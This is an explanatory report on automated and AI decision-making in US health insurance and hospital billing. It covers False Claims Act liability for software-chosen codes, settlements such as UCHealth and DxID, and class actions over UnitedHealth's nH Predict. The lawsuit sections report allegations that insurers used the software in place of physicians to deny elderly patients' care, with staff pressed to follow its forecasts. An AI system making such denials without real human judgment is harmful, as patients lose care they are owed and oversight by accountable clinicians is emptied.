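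Unlike software, a licensed doctor can notice an unusual circumstance, discuss the case with the treating physician and answer to a licensing board for the decision. This helps the patient only if the doctor has the time and authority to disagree.

Critics argue that the doctor often has neither. The reviewer then takes the blame for a decision the software effectively made, and the patient's outcome is the same. The insurer can tell a court that a physician decided, and the physician can respond that the insurer designed a queue of thousands of cases. Monahan, describing Oliva's article, adds that insurers train coverage software on data optimized for cost containment and protect the software as a trade secret, so outsiders can't easily tell who really made the decision.

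Training new software on old decisions creates a further risk for insurers. Tahir and Norman, in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, report that Stanford researchers warn against training AI on a system with many wrongful denials. Review in name only would make this worse, because a wrong denial that a doctor signed without reading would look like one that a doctor had confirmed.

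A rule that names a responsible clinician gives regulators something to enforce, which they would lose if the law let software refuse care alone. Critics are right that a signature proves little, and the speed of Cigna's reviews shows that this is a real problem. But regulators could tighten the rule with time records, blind re-review and a requirement that reviewers record their own judgment first.

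### Why hospitals keep coders

No comparable rule appears to require a hospital to have a person check every code before it bills. Federal rules do require human review later, when Medicare's reviewers check whether a hospital billed the right DRG. Physicians must decide questions about diagnoses and procedures, and people with coding experience must review technical coding issues, according to the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. Indiana's new law also places duties on hospitals and doctors that use AI to prepare claims.

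Hospitals keep coders mainly because their reviews can pay for themselves. If a coder earns $40 an hour and spends 11 minutes on a record, about the time the CliniCoCo coders took with software, each review costs about $7. A missed complication can be worth $1,900, so finding one in about every 260 records covers the cost. An insurer, by contrast, loses the savings from a wrongful denial when its reviewer corrects it.

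Removing unsupported codes also limits the hospital's liability under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly billing the federal government falsely, but this benefit is less certain than the added revenue.

The financial case for human review mostly disappears on routine visits, where the software is accurate and an extra diagnosis rarely changes the payment. Since no law prevents it, a hospital can then stop checking altogether. HCA expects part of its AI savings this year to come from automating revenue management, which includes coding and billing.

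## Liability for wrong bills

A hospital or doctor that bills a government program is responsible for the claim, whether a person or software chose the codes. If the claim was too high, the provider owes the difference even if everyone acted honestly. The provider faces penalties only if it knew the claim was false, avoided finding out, or ignored a serious risk that it was false. The codes alone are rarely enough to establish this, so these cases usually depend on what coders and auditors reported and how managers responded.

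### What the government has to prove

The main federal law is the False Claims Act, which applies to any person who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented, a false or fraudulent claim", according to the U.S. Code's *False claims*. Software isn't a person in law, so responsibility falls on the people and companies that use or sell it. Claims include requests to contractors that spend government money, so a hospital's bill to a Medicare Advantage plan can count.

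The claim must first be false, which in a coding case usually means that the medical record doesn't support the code. This is harder to prove where the rules leave room for judgment. In the Amazon study, auditors accepted most of the codes on which two teams disagreed, and it is hard to call a code false if a careful auditor would accept it. Emergency visit levels leave still more room for judgment, because each hospital may set its own criteria.

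The falsehood must also be material, meaning it has a natural tendency to influence payment or could influence it. A false major complication that moves a hospital stay into a higher-paying group is clearly material. A wrong diagnosis on a routine emergency visit may not be material if Medicare would have paid the same amount without it. The same diagnosis could be material in Medicare Advantage, where it may raise what Medicare pays the plan the following year.

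Finally, the defendant must have acted knowingly, a requirement lawyers call scienter. Under the Act, actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard all meet this requirement, and the government doesn't have to prove specific intent to defraud.

### Why the submitter's actual belief matters

The Supreme Court explained these three forms in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), in which whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid for drugs. Both programs often cap payment for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains reported their full retail prices even though they had offered customers discounts for years. The whistleblowers had evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were their usual and customary prices and tried to hide the discounted prices.

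A lower court had ruled for the companies because "usual and customary" could reasonably mean the retail price. On that view, it made no difference what the companies themselves believed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that scienter depends on what the defendant knew and believed when it submitted the claim:

- Actual knowledge means being aware that the claim is false.
- Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that it is false and intentionally avoiding steps to check.
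- Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false and submitting it anyway.

Many medical coding terms are as vague as "usual and customary", including the "moderate" and "high" decision making that separate level 4 and level 5 emergency visits. If a hospital's software bills many borderline visits at level 5 and its managers honestly think that level is right, they haven't knowingly submitted false claims, even if a court later reads the rule differently. Managers who think the visits belong at level 4 but bill level 5 anyway can't defend themselves with a reasonable reading of the rule that nobody at the hospital believed.

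With autonomous coding, a claim may be submitted without anyone having looked at it, so nobody had any belief about it. In a June 2026 analysis of AI billing tools, the law firm McGuireWoods says the relevant question is then what the provider knew about how the system worked, which risks the provider had identified and how it responded to them.

### Damages and penalties

A defendant found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalties matter most when claims are small and numerous, as they are in routine medical billing. A hospital that knowingly submits 1,000 false claims, each overpaid by $80, would owe $240,000 plus 1,000 penalties.

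| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | 1,000 × $80 | $80,000 |
| Tripled damages | 3 × $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Minimum penalties | 1,000 × $14,308 | $14,308,000 |
| Maximum penalties | 1,000 × $28,619 | $28,619,000 |

At the minimum penalty rates, the hospital would owe about $14.5 million for an $80,000 overpayment. The rates come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015* and date from July 2025. They normally rise each year with inflation, but a government shutdown prevented officials from collecting the price data for October 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget office (OMB) therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

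A court might not allow the full $14.3 million, because the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out a $7.5 million award of damages and penalties against an Iowa sleep clinic, as Arnold & Porter's *78 Times Is Not the Charm* (2024) reports. The court held that the trial judge should have limited the ratio between the punitive part of the award and the actual loss, according to Greene Espel's *False Claims Corner*. In the example above, the minimum penalties are 179 times the loss.

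Trial courts have made similar cuts. A Minnesota court capped penalties at twice the actual damages, which reduced a judgment from $487 million to $216.7 million (Hall Render, *Minnesota District Court Cites Excessive Fines Clause to Limit FCA Penalties*, 2024). The same cap would reduce the hospital's bill in the example to $400,000. In February 2025, a Texas court substantially reduced $448 million in penalties in a Medicare billing case (Polsinelli, *Federal Court Finds False Claims Act Penalty Unconstitutionally Excessive*). But courts disagree about the test for an excessive penalty, so a hospital can't count on a particular cap (Jones Day, *Eighth Circuit Holds Penalties in Non-Intervened FCA Case Violate Excessive Fines Clause*, 2024).

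A court may also reduce the damages from triple to double if the defendant tells the government everything it knows about the violation within 30 days of learning of it, is not aware of any investigation at that time, and cooperates fully.

### Repaying honest errors

An honest error brings no penalties, but the hospital must still return the money. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Returning of Overpayments*, a hospital or doctor that identifies an overpayment from original Medicare must report and return it within 60 days or by the due date of any related cost report, whichever is later. Since CMS revised the rule in December 2024, a hospital has "identified" an overpayment when it knowingly receives or keeps one. "Knowingly" has the same three meanings as in the False Claims Act. According to the National Law Review, the revision removed the concern that ordinary negligence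 could start the 60-day period.

The rule allows extra time when one error suggests there may be others. Suppose that on March 1 an auditor finds an unsupported code and traces it to a setting in the coding software. The hospital would normally have until April 30 to repay. If it investigates in good faith whether the same setting affected other claims, the deadline is suspended until it has calculated the total, or until August 28 (180 days after the first finding) at the latest. The hospital can estimate the total from a statistical sample, as long as it describes its method. The duty to repay covers overpayments the hospital identifies within six years of receiving the money.

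This makes it risky to correct only the errors that an audit finds. In the earlier example, software billed 300 of 10,000 visits incorrectly, and an audit of 100 records found about three of them. If each error led to an $80 overpayment to the hospital, the three total $240 and all 300 total $24,000. A hospital that refunds $240 and decides not to look for the rest could be accused of deliberate ignorance.

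Keeping the money past the deadline can turn an honest error into a violation of the False Claims Act, which also penalizes anyone who knowingly avoids a debt to the government. This part of the Act isn't limited to Medicare. *Medical Lab to Pay Over $20 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* (Smoak, 2026) describes an October settlement in which the laboratory company Signal agreed to pay more than $20.5 million. The government alleged that Signal had submitted false claims to another federal health agency and knowingly avoided repaying the money.

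The table shows how the same wrong code can lead to different results.

| What happened at the hospital | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Nobody had reason to suspect the software | Repay once someone identifies the error |
| An audit found a pattern, and the hospital fixed it and repaid in time | Repay, with little risk of penalties |
| Managers suspected a pattern and told the auditors not to look | Possible deliberate ignorance |
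| Coders reported a pattern and the hospital kept billing | Possible actual knowledge or reckless disregard |
| The hospital confirmed the overpayment and kept the money | Possible liability for avoiding repayment |

### Whistleblower suits

The government often learns of false bills from employees. A private person can sue on its behalf in a qui tam suit. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A successful whistleblower usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered.

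Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in fiscal 2025, the most in any year, and they produced more than three-quarters of the record $6.8 billion the government recovered under the Act, according to McGuireWoods. Employees are especially important in coding cases because a claim doesn't show who or what chose the code, but a coder or auditor may have seen the software's settings and the complaints about it.

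Whistleblowers' right to sue has become less secure. In 2024 a Florida judge ruled that their suits violate the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2026 but sent the case back for the judge to consider two other constitutional objections (Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). Similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts (Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*). The Justice Department has also encouraged its prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026).

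### The University of Colorado Health case

The clearest example of liability for automated coding involves a simple rule rather than AI. In November 2024, University of Colorado Health (UCHealth), a large hospital system, agreed to pay $23 million over its emergency department bills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*, UCHealth hospitals automatically billed certain visits at level 5, the highest level, from November 2017 through March 2021.

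Under the rule, a visit became a level 5, the highest level, if staff checked the patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient spent in the department. A patient who stayed three hours and had four checks would qualify, however minor the illness. The only exception was for stays of less than an hour. The Colorado Sun found that Medicare paid the system's main hospital $621.39 for a level 5 visit and $85.89 for a level 1, the lowest.

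The government alleged that UCHealth's rule did not reasonably reflect the resources its hospitals used, and that UCHealth knew this. The government could not win just by showing that other hospitals used different criteria.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* cites evidence that UCHealth knew about the problem. It alleges that UCHealth received numerous complaints about the rule from its own coding employees. It also alleges that patients complained, that UCHealth responded to them individually without changing the rule, and that CMS reports consistently identified UCHealth as a "High Outlier" for level 5 billing.

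The whistleblower, Timothy Sanders, had worked for UCHealth as an auditor handling patients' complaints about overcharging. According to his complaint, which The Colorado Sun quotes, UCHealth reduced a bill if the patient objected but otherwise did not check that emergency bills were correct. He received $3.91 million, or 17 percent of the settlement.

UCHealth denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid long and costly litigation. The settlement isn't an admission, and no court decided whether the claims were false or what UCHealth knew. UCHealth also refused to sign an integrity agreement that would have put its compliance under federal oversight, according to HHS-OIG's *UCHealth Agrees To Pay $23M To Resolve Allegations Of Fraudulent Billing* (2024). The inspector general therefore kept the right to exclude UCHealth from federal health programs, a far more serious threat to a hospital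 than the $23 million payment.

Half of the $23 million was restitution, so UCHealth paid about twice what the government treated as its loss. The per-claim penalties may still have influenced the settlement. If a typical overpayment was close to today's $182 difference between levels 4 and 5, $11.5 million represents about 63,000 claims. Minimum penalties at the current rate would total roughly $900 million. A court would be unlikely to award that much, but few hospitals would want to risk a trial.

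If the government's account is right, UCHealth's human check worked to the extent that coders noticed the problem and reported it, but they apparently had no power to change the rule. The government made their warnings part of its case against UCHealth.

### Cases about AI coding

No False Claims Act judgment or settlement through November 2026 appears to be based on codes that an AI system chose. The nearest example may be a case described by Rose (2025), a health care lawyer, in which an electronic record system generated text about a procedure from a template, without any input from the treating doctor. The government objected to the text, and the case ended in a multimillion-dollar settlement and an integrity agreement. AI scribes raise a similar issue if they add details to a note that the doctor signs without reading.

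Lawyers expect AI cases to follow. Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024) treats UCHealth's automatic rule as a warning to hospitals that use AI. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million* suggests that the Kaiser settlement, over diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, may foreshadow closer scrutiny of data analytics and AI. These firms sell advice to the companies at risk, so they have some reason to emphasize the danger, but the Act's wording doesn't distinguish between a fixed rule and a language model.

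A language model could make knowledge harder to prove, because there is no written rule like UCHealth's for a coder to object to. But the software may leave a better record in other ways. McGuireWoods notes that AI billing systems commonly keep confidence scores, exception reports and logs of what users overrode. These records may show that someone lowered a confidence threshold or bypassed a queue of doubtful claims to get bills out faster.

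### Whether human review protects the hospital

Human review can reduce the number of false claims and show that the hospital took reasonable care over the rest, but it doesn't make the hospital immune from liability. McGuireWoods recommends naming a person responsible for AI billing, auditing codes against earlier practice after the software goes live, examining why people override the software, and testing each vendor update before it affects claims. It also warns that a vendor's "clean claim" rate of 98 percent is no defense. The rate is the share of claims that insurers accepted without asking for corrections, and an insurer can easily accept a wrong code that looks plausible.

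A token sign-off offers much less protection. In the 3M example, coders opened each record and clicked to accept codes that their employer had trained them not to review. A hospital that does this can't honestly say that a coder checked each claim, and its logs might show that each "check" took a second or two. The clicks alone don't prove that the hospital knew the codes were wrong. They would be most damaging if managers also had an audit showing that the software often overcoded, because the hospital would then have known about the risk and known that nobody was checking for it.

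A hospital that openly sends some codes without review could be in a stronger position. Suppose regular audits show that its software is right on 98 percent of simple visits, that some errors raise the payment and others lower it, and that the software makes fewer errors than the hospital's coders did. The hospital knows that about 200 of every 10,000 claims will be wrong, but not which ones. It could argue that this risk is not "unjustifiable", since replacing the software with coders would produce more false claims. The argument would be much weaker if the software were wrong on 20 percent of visits, or if nearly all its errors raised the payment. Courts have not yet decided how high an error rate a hospital can knowingly accept from AI coding.

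Checking bills for errors in only one direction can itself create liability. The hospital reviewer in the earlier example, who mainly looks for missed revenue, will leave most unsupported codes in place. If that reviewer sees an unsupported code and leaves it because removing it would lower the payment, that decision is evidence against the hospital. Several of the largest Medicare Advantage cases concern reviews of this kind.

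### Coders and doctors

The Act applies to "any person", so an individual coder can be liable for knowingly assigning false codes. In practice, the government has little reason to pursue a coder who makes honest mistakes or follows the employer's policy, because the employer received the money and can repay it. A coder who invents diagnoses or helps hide a scheme faces much greater risk, including criminal prosecution. UCHealth's settlement did not release the company or any individuals from possible criminal liability.

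A coder who thinks the software is producing false codes should report the problem in writing and refuse to approve codes that the medical record doesn't support. The False Claims Act forbids employers from retaliating against people who try to stop violations, and a worker fired for doing so can seek reinstatement and double back pay. This protection also helps keep bills accurate, because coders who fear for their jobs will report fewer errors.

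A doctor who bills Medicare is in the same position as a hospital that does. Doctors who don't submit claims can still cause a false one by knowingly signing a note that describes an examination they never performed. The coding guidelines make the doctor accountable for the diagnosis, and the Act makes no exception for notes drafted by an AI scribe. But a doctor who carefully documents a visit and has no part in the billing isn't responsible for a coder's later mistake.

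### When a coding vendor is liable

A vendor that never submits a claim can be liable if it knowingly causes someone else to submit a false one. The leading example is DxID, which reviewed medical records for Medicare Advantage plans. Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, New York, created DxID as a subsidiary that also sold its services to other insurers. DxID searched old records for additional diagnoses that could raise payments to the plans and asked doctors for information to support those diagnoses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M*.

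The government alleged that from 2011 through at least 2017, Independent Health knowingly submitted diagnoses that members' records didn't support, with the help of DxID and its founder and chief executive, Betsy Gaffney. In a settlement announced in December 2024, Independent Health agreed to pay $34.5 million for itself and DxID, which had closed in 2021, and up to $63.5 million more depending on later events. The amount was based on what the insurer could afford.

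Gaffney agreed to pay a separate $2 million. The government had named Gaffney personally in its 2021 complaint, according to HHS-OIG's *United States Intervenes and Files Complaint in False Claims Act Suit* (2021), so closing the company did not end the executive's exposure to liability. KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* reports that neither Gaffney nor Independent Health admitted wrongdoing, and no court determined liability.

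One of DxID's customers also paid, even though it had hired DxID to find the codes it submitted. The customer was Group Health Cooperative, an insurer that had employed the whistleblower, Teresa Ross, and later became part of Kaiser. Kaiser settled the claims against Group Health for $6.4 million in 2020 (Becker's, *Medicare Advantage insurer to pay up to $98M*).

Other vendors have settled similar allegations. Matrix, HealthFair and HealthFair's founder agreed to pay $56.5 million, including $15 million from the founder (U.S. Department of Justice, *Matrix, HealthFair and HealthFair Founder Agree to Pay $56.5M*). In August 2026, a company that manages primary care practices agreed to pay $14.1 million over allegations that it caused inaccurate diagnosis codes to reach Medicare Advantage (Sidley, *$14.1 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Medicare Advantage Coding Scrutiny*).

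DxID was much more involved in choosing diagnoses than a company that sells a general coding tool and lets the hospital set it up. The government would find it harder to show that the seller of a general tool caused a particular false claim, and the seller may not know how its customers use the tool. Its position would look more like DxID's if it chose the settings, learned from its own tests that they produced unsupported codes, and kept them because customers earned more with them.

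A vendor's penalties may also be smaller. In *Bornstein*, a 1976 case quoted in Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *False Claims Act Penalties*, the Supreme Court based the number of penalties on a subcontractor's own acts that caused false claims, not on the number of claims another company then submitted. If a court treated knowingly releasing a faulty software update as a single act, a vendor that caused the 1,000 false claims in the earlier example could owe $240,000 in damages and one penalty of at least $14,308. The hospital, if it also knew, could owe 1,000 penalties. The vendor might owe more if it also made false statements of its own. Courts might also count acts differently when software codes claims continuously, but how they would do so is uncertain.

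### What vendor contracts change

A contract can shift a loss between the hospital and the vendor, but it can't stop the government from pursuing the hospital. McGuireWoods reports that many vendor contracts make the customer solely responsible for following the law and don't promise error-free service. Some require the hospital to indemnify the vendor (cover its losses) if the hospital's use of the software leads to a claim over billing errors. These contracts almost never give the hospital similar protection from the vendor's mistakes.

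Disclaimers in the software contract can hurt the hospital in a fraud case. The government could use the contract as proof that the hospital knew the software had limits and accepted responsibility for checking it. This argument seems stronger if the hospital did no checking. But a standard disclaimer is weak evidence that anyone knew a particular code was wrong, and a hospital with good audits could rebut the argument fairly easily.

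A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask the vendor to pay for errors its software causes, give notice before changing the model, and keep the logs needed to trace a wrong code. A promise to pay may still be worth little if the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees or the vendor goes out of business. Courts have also generally refused to let a company that knowingly submitted false claims pass its liability under the Act to someone else.

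### Insurers that submit codes and insurers that pay bills

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer itself submits diagnosis codes to the government and can be liable if it knows they are false, even if they came from a doctor, a vendor or software. Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over allegations that it failed to withdraw inaccurate diagnosis codes and falsely certified its data, according to ICD10monitor's *DOJ Announces $117.7 Million Settlement to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. Bass, Berry & Sims also lists a $172 million settlement by Cigna over reviews of medical records and assessments in members' homes.

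Medical practices paid through these plans have the same problem. The Villages Health System in Florida, which was already bankrupt, agreed in August 2026 to pay more than $541.5 million over false diagnosis codes that it had disclosed itself, according to Law360's *Bankrupt Villages Health System Agrees To $541.5M FCA Deal*.

For wrong bills under ordinary commercial insurance, the insurer relies on its contract with the hospital and on state law. The False Claims Act usually doesn't apply because no government money is involved. An insurer that decides it overpaid typically asks for a refund or deducts the amount from later payments. Many states limit how far back it can go, often to a year or two, with an exception for fraud. The hospital can dispute the decision, first under the contract and then usually in arbitration or court.

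Intent matters less in billing disputes with private insurers than in federal fraud cases. An insurer can often recover an overpayment caused by an honest mistake, so a hospital gains little by proving that it trusted its software. Deliberate false billing is more serious because federal criminal law on health care fraud covers private plans, and California and Illinois let whistleblowers sue over fraud against private insurers.

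### What patients can do about a wrong bill

A patient isn't responsible for the codes a hospital submits, but may still pay too much if they are wrong. The patient can start by asking for an itemized bill with the codes and a copy of the medical record, and then ask the hospital to review the coding. An insured patient should also ask the insurer to check the claim, because the patient's share depends on the amount the insurer allows. If the hospital corrects the claim, it should refund any excess the patient paid. People with Medicare can appeal a payment decision or report suspected false billing to the program.

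A government settlement may not bring patients any money. The UCHealth agreement stops the health system from seeking further payment from patients for the covered bills, but it doesn't refund those who had already paid. If the $11.5 million in restitution represented the 80 percent that Medicare normally pays, patients and their supplemental insurers would have paid roughly another $2.9 million. Patients can't use the False Claims Act to recover their own losses. Their usual options are to complain to the state attorney general or sue under state contract or consumer protection law, but a lawyer may cost far more than the roughly $36 at stake when one visit is billed at an inflated level.

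People without insurance, or who choose not to use it, can dispute a bill through a separate federal process under the No Surprises Act. A hospital or doctor must give them a good-faith estimate of the cost when they schedule care at least three business days ahead or ask for an estimate. If the bill is at least $400 above that provider's estimate, the patient can open a dispute within 120 days of receiving the bill, for a $25 fee. An independent reviewer then decides what the patient owes. While the dispute is open, the provider can't send the bill to a debt collector.

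A patient with a $600 estimate could dispute a bill of $1,050 but not one of $950. The process compares the bill with the estimate and doesn't directly check whether the codes were right. If software chose the same wrong code for both, the patient has nothing to dispute. The process is also little help after an emergency, because the patient normally has no estimate.

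## Lawsuits over automated denials

Patients have brought class actions against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over denials they say were made by software. In each suit, a judge let some claims go ahead and dismissed others or accepted that they had failed. The surviving claims depend mostly on what the insurer told its members about who would make coverage decisions. Federal law blocks many of the more obvious claims, such as that the insurer acted unreasonably.

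### The claims against UnitedHealth

The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff filed the Minnesota suit over nH Predict in November 2023. The amended complaint of April 2024 names eight plaintiffs, including Lokken's estate but not Tetzloff's. UnitedHealth had refused to cover care for each of them after a serious illness or injury. They allege that the company replaced physicians' judgment with nH Predict's forecasts and required staff to follow the forecasts or risk losing their jobs.

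The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the model had a 90 percent error rate. That figure comes from the alleged share of appeals that succeed, which, as explained earlier, isn't an error rate. The amended complaint also alleges that over 80 percent of prior authorization denials are reversed, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

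The 90 percent figure may not describe UnitedHealth. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and says it appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. According to JD Supra, the suit against Humana alleges the same 90 percent success rate. This supports UnitedHealth's explanation, because two insurers are unlikely to have identical rates. No court has ruled on whether the figure is right, and the patients may no longer need it, because their remaining claims don't depend on it.

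### Unfinished appeals

A Medicare patient usually can't sue over a denial before finishing the government's appeals process. In the process that applied to the patients in this case, an independent review organization reviews the denial and then reconsiders it, an administrative law judge hears the appeal, and the Medicare Appeals Council makes the final decision. None of the eight patients had completed all four steps, so UnitedHealth asked Judge John Tunheim to dismiss the suit.

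The patients argued that the appeals requirement didn't apply because they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions, not the denials themselves. Tunheim disagreed, but in February 2025 he excused them from the requirement, partly because waiting could cause harm that a later payment wouldn't undo. Patients who can't afford nursing care in the meantime go without it, and some allegedly got worse or died.

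The patients might also have been unable to finish the appeals process. They allege that UnitedHealth answered each successful appeal with a new denial and paid the few claims that came close to the last step, so that no case reached a final decision.

At that stage Tunheim had to assume that these allegations were true. UnitedHealth denies them and still lists unfinished appeals among its 23 defenses. If its records show that it did neither of the things alleged, it will have a much better argument that the patients should have finished their appeals.

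### How Medicare law displaced most of the claims

The other obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. All seven of the patients' claims relied on state law. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans "supersede any State law or regulation", apart from laws on licensing and solvency. Until 2003, a state law was preempted only if it was inconsistent with a federal standard. Congress then removed that condition, and the appeals court that covers Minnesota now treats a state law as preempted if it regulates the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrates the standard's purpose.

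| Claim | Result | Tunheim's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The court only has to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with its own documents |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | Survived | Same |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The court would have to decide what care Medicare covers |
| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | The court would have to decide whether the denials and the use of nH Predict were reasonable |
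| Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Dismissed | Federal rules already govern how and when plans decide |

The two surviving claims rest on a sentence in UnitedHealth's coverage documents. It says that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, and it doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Tunheim denied UnitedHealth's request for permission to seek reconsideration but clarified that the patients can sue only over breaches of the terms in those documents.

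A federal rule requires a health professional to review a medical denial, and Tunheim cited that rule as one reason patients can't sue under state law over an unreasonable review. Their case can proceed only because UnitedHealth also made a written promise. An insurer could probably avoid similar suits by rewording that promise to say that software helps its staff decide. The federal rule would still apply, but CMS would have to enforce it.

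The wording names clinical staff as well as physicians, so UnitedHealth might satisfy it if a nurse read the file and ended coverage. That would be much harder to argue if staff had to follow a forecast, since neither a nurse nor a doctor would then have made a real decision.

### UnitedHealth's defense

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of its process. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They use nH Predict to help plan a patient's care. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. New medical directors train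 for 8 to 12 weeks.

Even if this is accurate, the forecast could still determine which cases reach a doctor. If coordinators approve care until the forecast date and then refer the case to a medical director who nearly always ends coverage, the software would determine when coverage ends, even though a physician signed every denial. The forecast matters much less if coordinators refer cases based on the therapists' notes.

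The question can't be answered from the number of doctors either, because the brief gives staffing figures without a caseload. Each medical director would have about four possible denials per working day if 500 arrived in total, but about 82 if 10,000 arrived, which would leave roughly six minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

UnitedHealth wanted to address first whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians when it denied nursing facility care to the named patients. If it had not, it could have asked the court to end the case before the patients gathered evidence about anyone else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on March 9, 2026 ordered much wider disclosure. The table summarizes the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

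| UnitedHealth must hand over | It may withhold |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for nursing facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where it doesn't use nH Predict |
| Records of how nH Predict works, its goals and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions | The source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind it |
| Savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
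| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for the coordinators and medical directors involved | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board, and of government investigations into AI and post-acute claims | Its own internal investigations of other AI tools |

Elkins wasn't persuaded that the source code and data were relevant to a contract claim. The patients can therefore find out what UnitedHealth wanted the software to do and how the company treated staff who disagreed with the software, but they can't run it to see how often it is wrong.

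The order goes back to 2017 so that the patients can compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it adopted the tool. Elkins cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, which is a good reason to examine both periods. However, naviHealth began reviewing these cases and UnitedHealth started using the tool in the same month, July 2019, so the increase could have come from new reviewers, new targets or the software. The pay and discipline records may help to distinguish these causes.

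UnitedHealth missed the first deadline, March 30, and Elkins gave it until April 29. Its lawyers blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*).

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until December 31 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue for everyone in the same position. Under that order, the case would be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September Elkins extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to the others. Georgetown Law, which tracks health lawsuits, lists a further scheduling order on September 18 but no settlement or judgment up to that date.

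### The suit against Humana

Patients who sued Humana allege that it also used nH Predict, which UnitedHealth owns. Two Humana members filed the suit in Kentucky in December 2023. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed by five plaintiffs in April 2024, alleges that Humana secretly used AI "in place of real doctors" to deny care to elderly patients.

Humana called the claims false and argued that the patients had to complete all four steps of the Medicare appeals process before suing, McKnight's reports. It also objected that they relied on a "patchwork" of state laws instead of federal Medicare standards (Becker's *Humana wants Medicare Advantage AI lawsuit thrown out*). In *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the patients replied that the appeals requirement covers only claims "arising under" the Medicare Act. Two months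 earlier, Tunheim had rejected essentially the same argument from the patients in the Minnesota case, but excused them from the requirement on other grounds.

According to Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the patients conceded at a hearing in April 2025 that federal law displaced three of their counts. The remaining counts relied partly on a statement that Humana would work with members' doctors to help them "get the most appropriate care". This promise is vaguer than UnitedHealth's because it doesn't specify who will make coverage decisions. A jury could find that Humana worked with the doctors and still used software to determine how long it would pay.

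On August 15, 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings allowed part of the suit against Humana to continue (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025)). She reasoned that federal law did not displace those claims because they were largely about whether the contract permits AI in claims review, not whether Medicare covers the care (Mealey's *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (2025)).

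MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025) lists fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith among the claims. They rest on Humana's alleged failure to tell members that it used the software. A fraud claim of this kind depends even less on accuracy than a contract claim does, because the alleged wrong is the failure to disclose.

After the ruling, the parties agreed to give Humana until September 12, 2025 to file its formal answer (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Agreed Order Regarding Extension of Time for Defendant to File Answer* (2025)). The parties normally exchange evidence next.

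### The suit against Cigna and the limits of ERISA

The Cigna case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, concerns employer health plans, so the obstacle is ERISA, the federal law on employer benefits, rather than Medicare law. ERISA lets members sue for benefits their plan owes them or for equitable relief, such as an order to follow the plan's rules. It generally doesn't compensate them for pain or a worsening illness, and it doesn't allow punitive damages.

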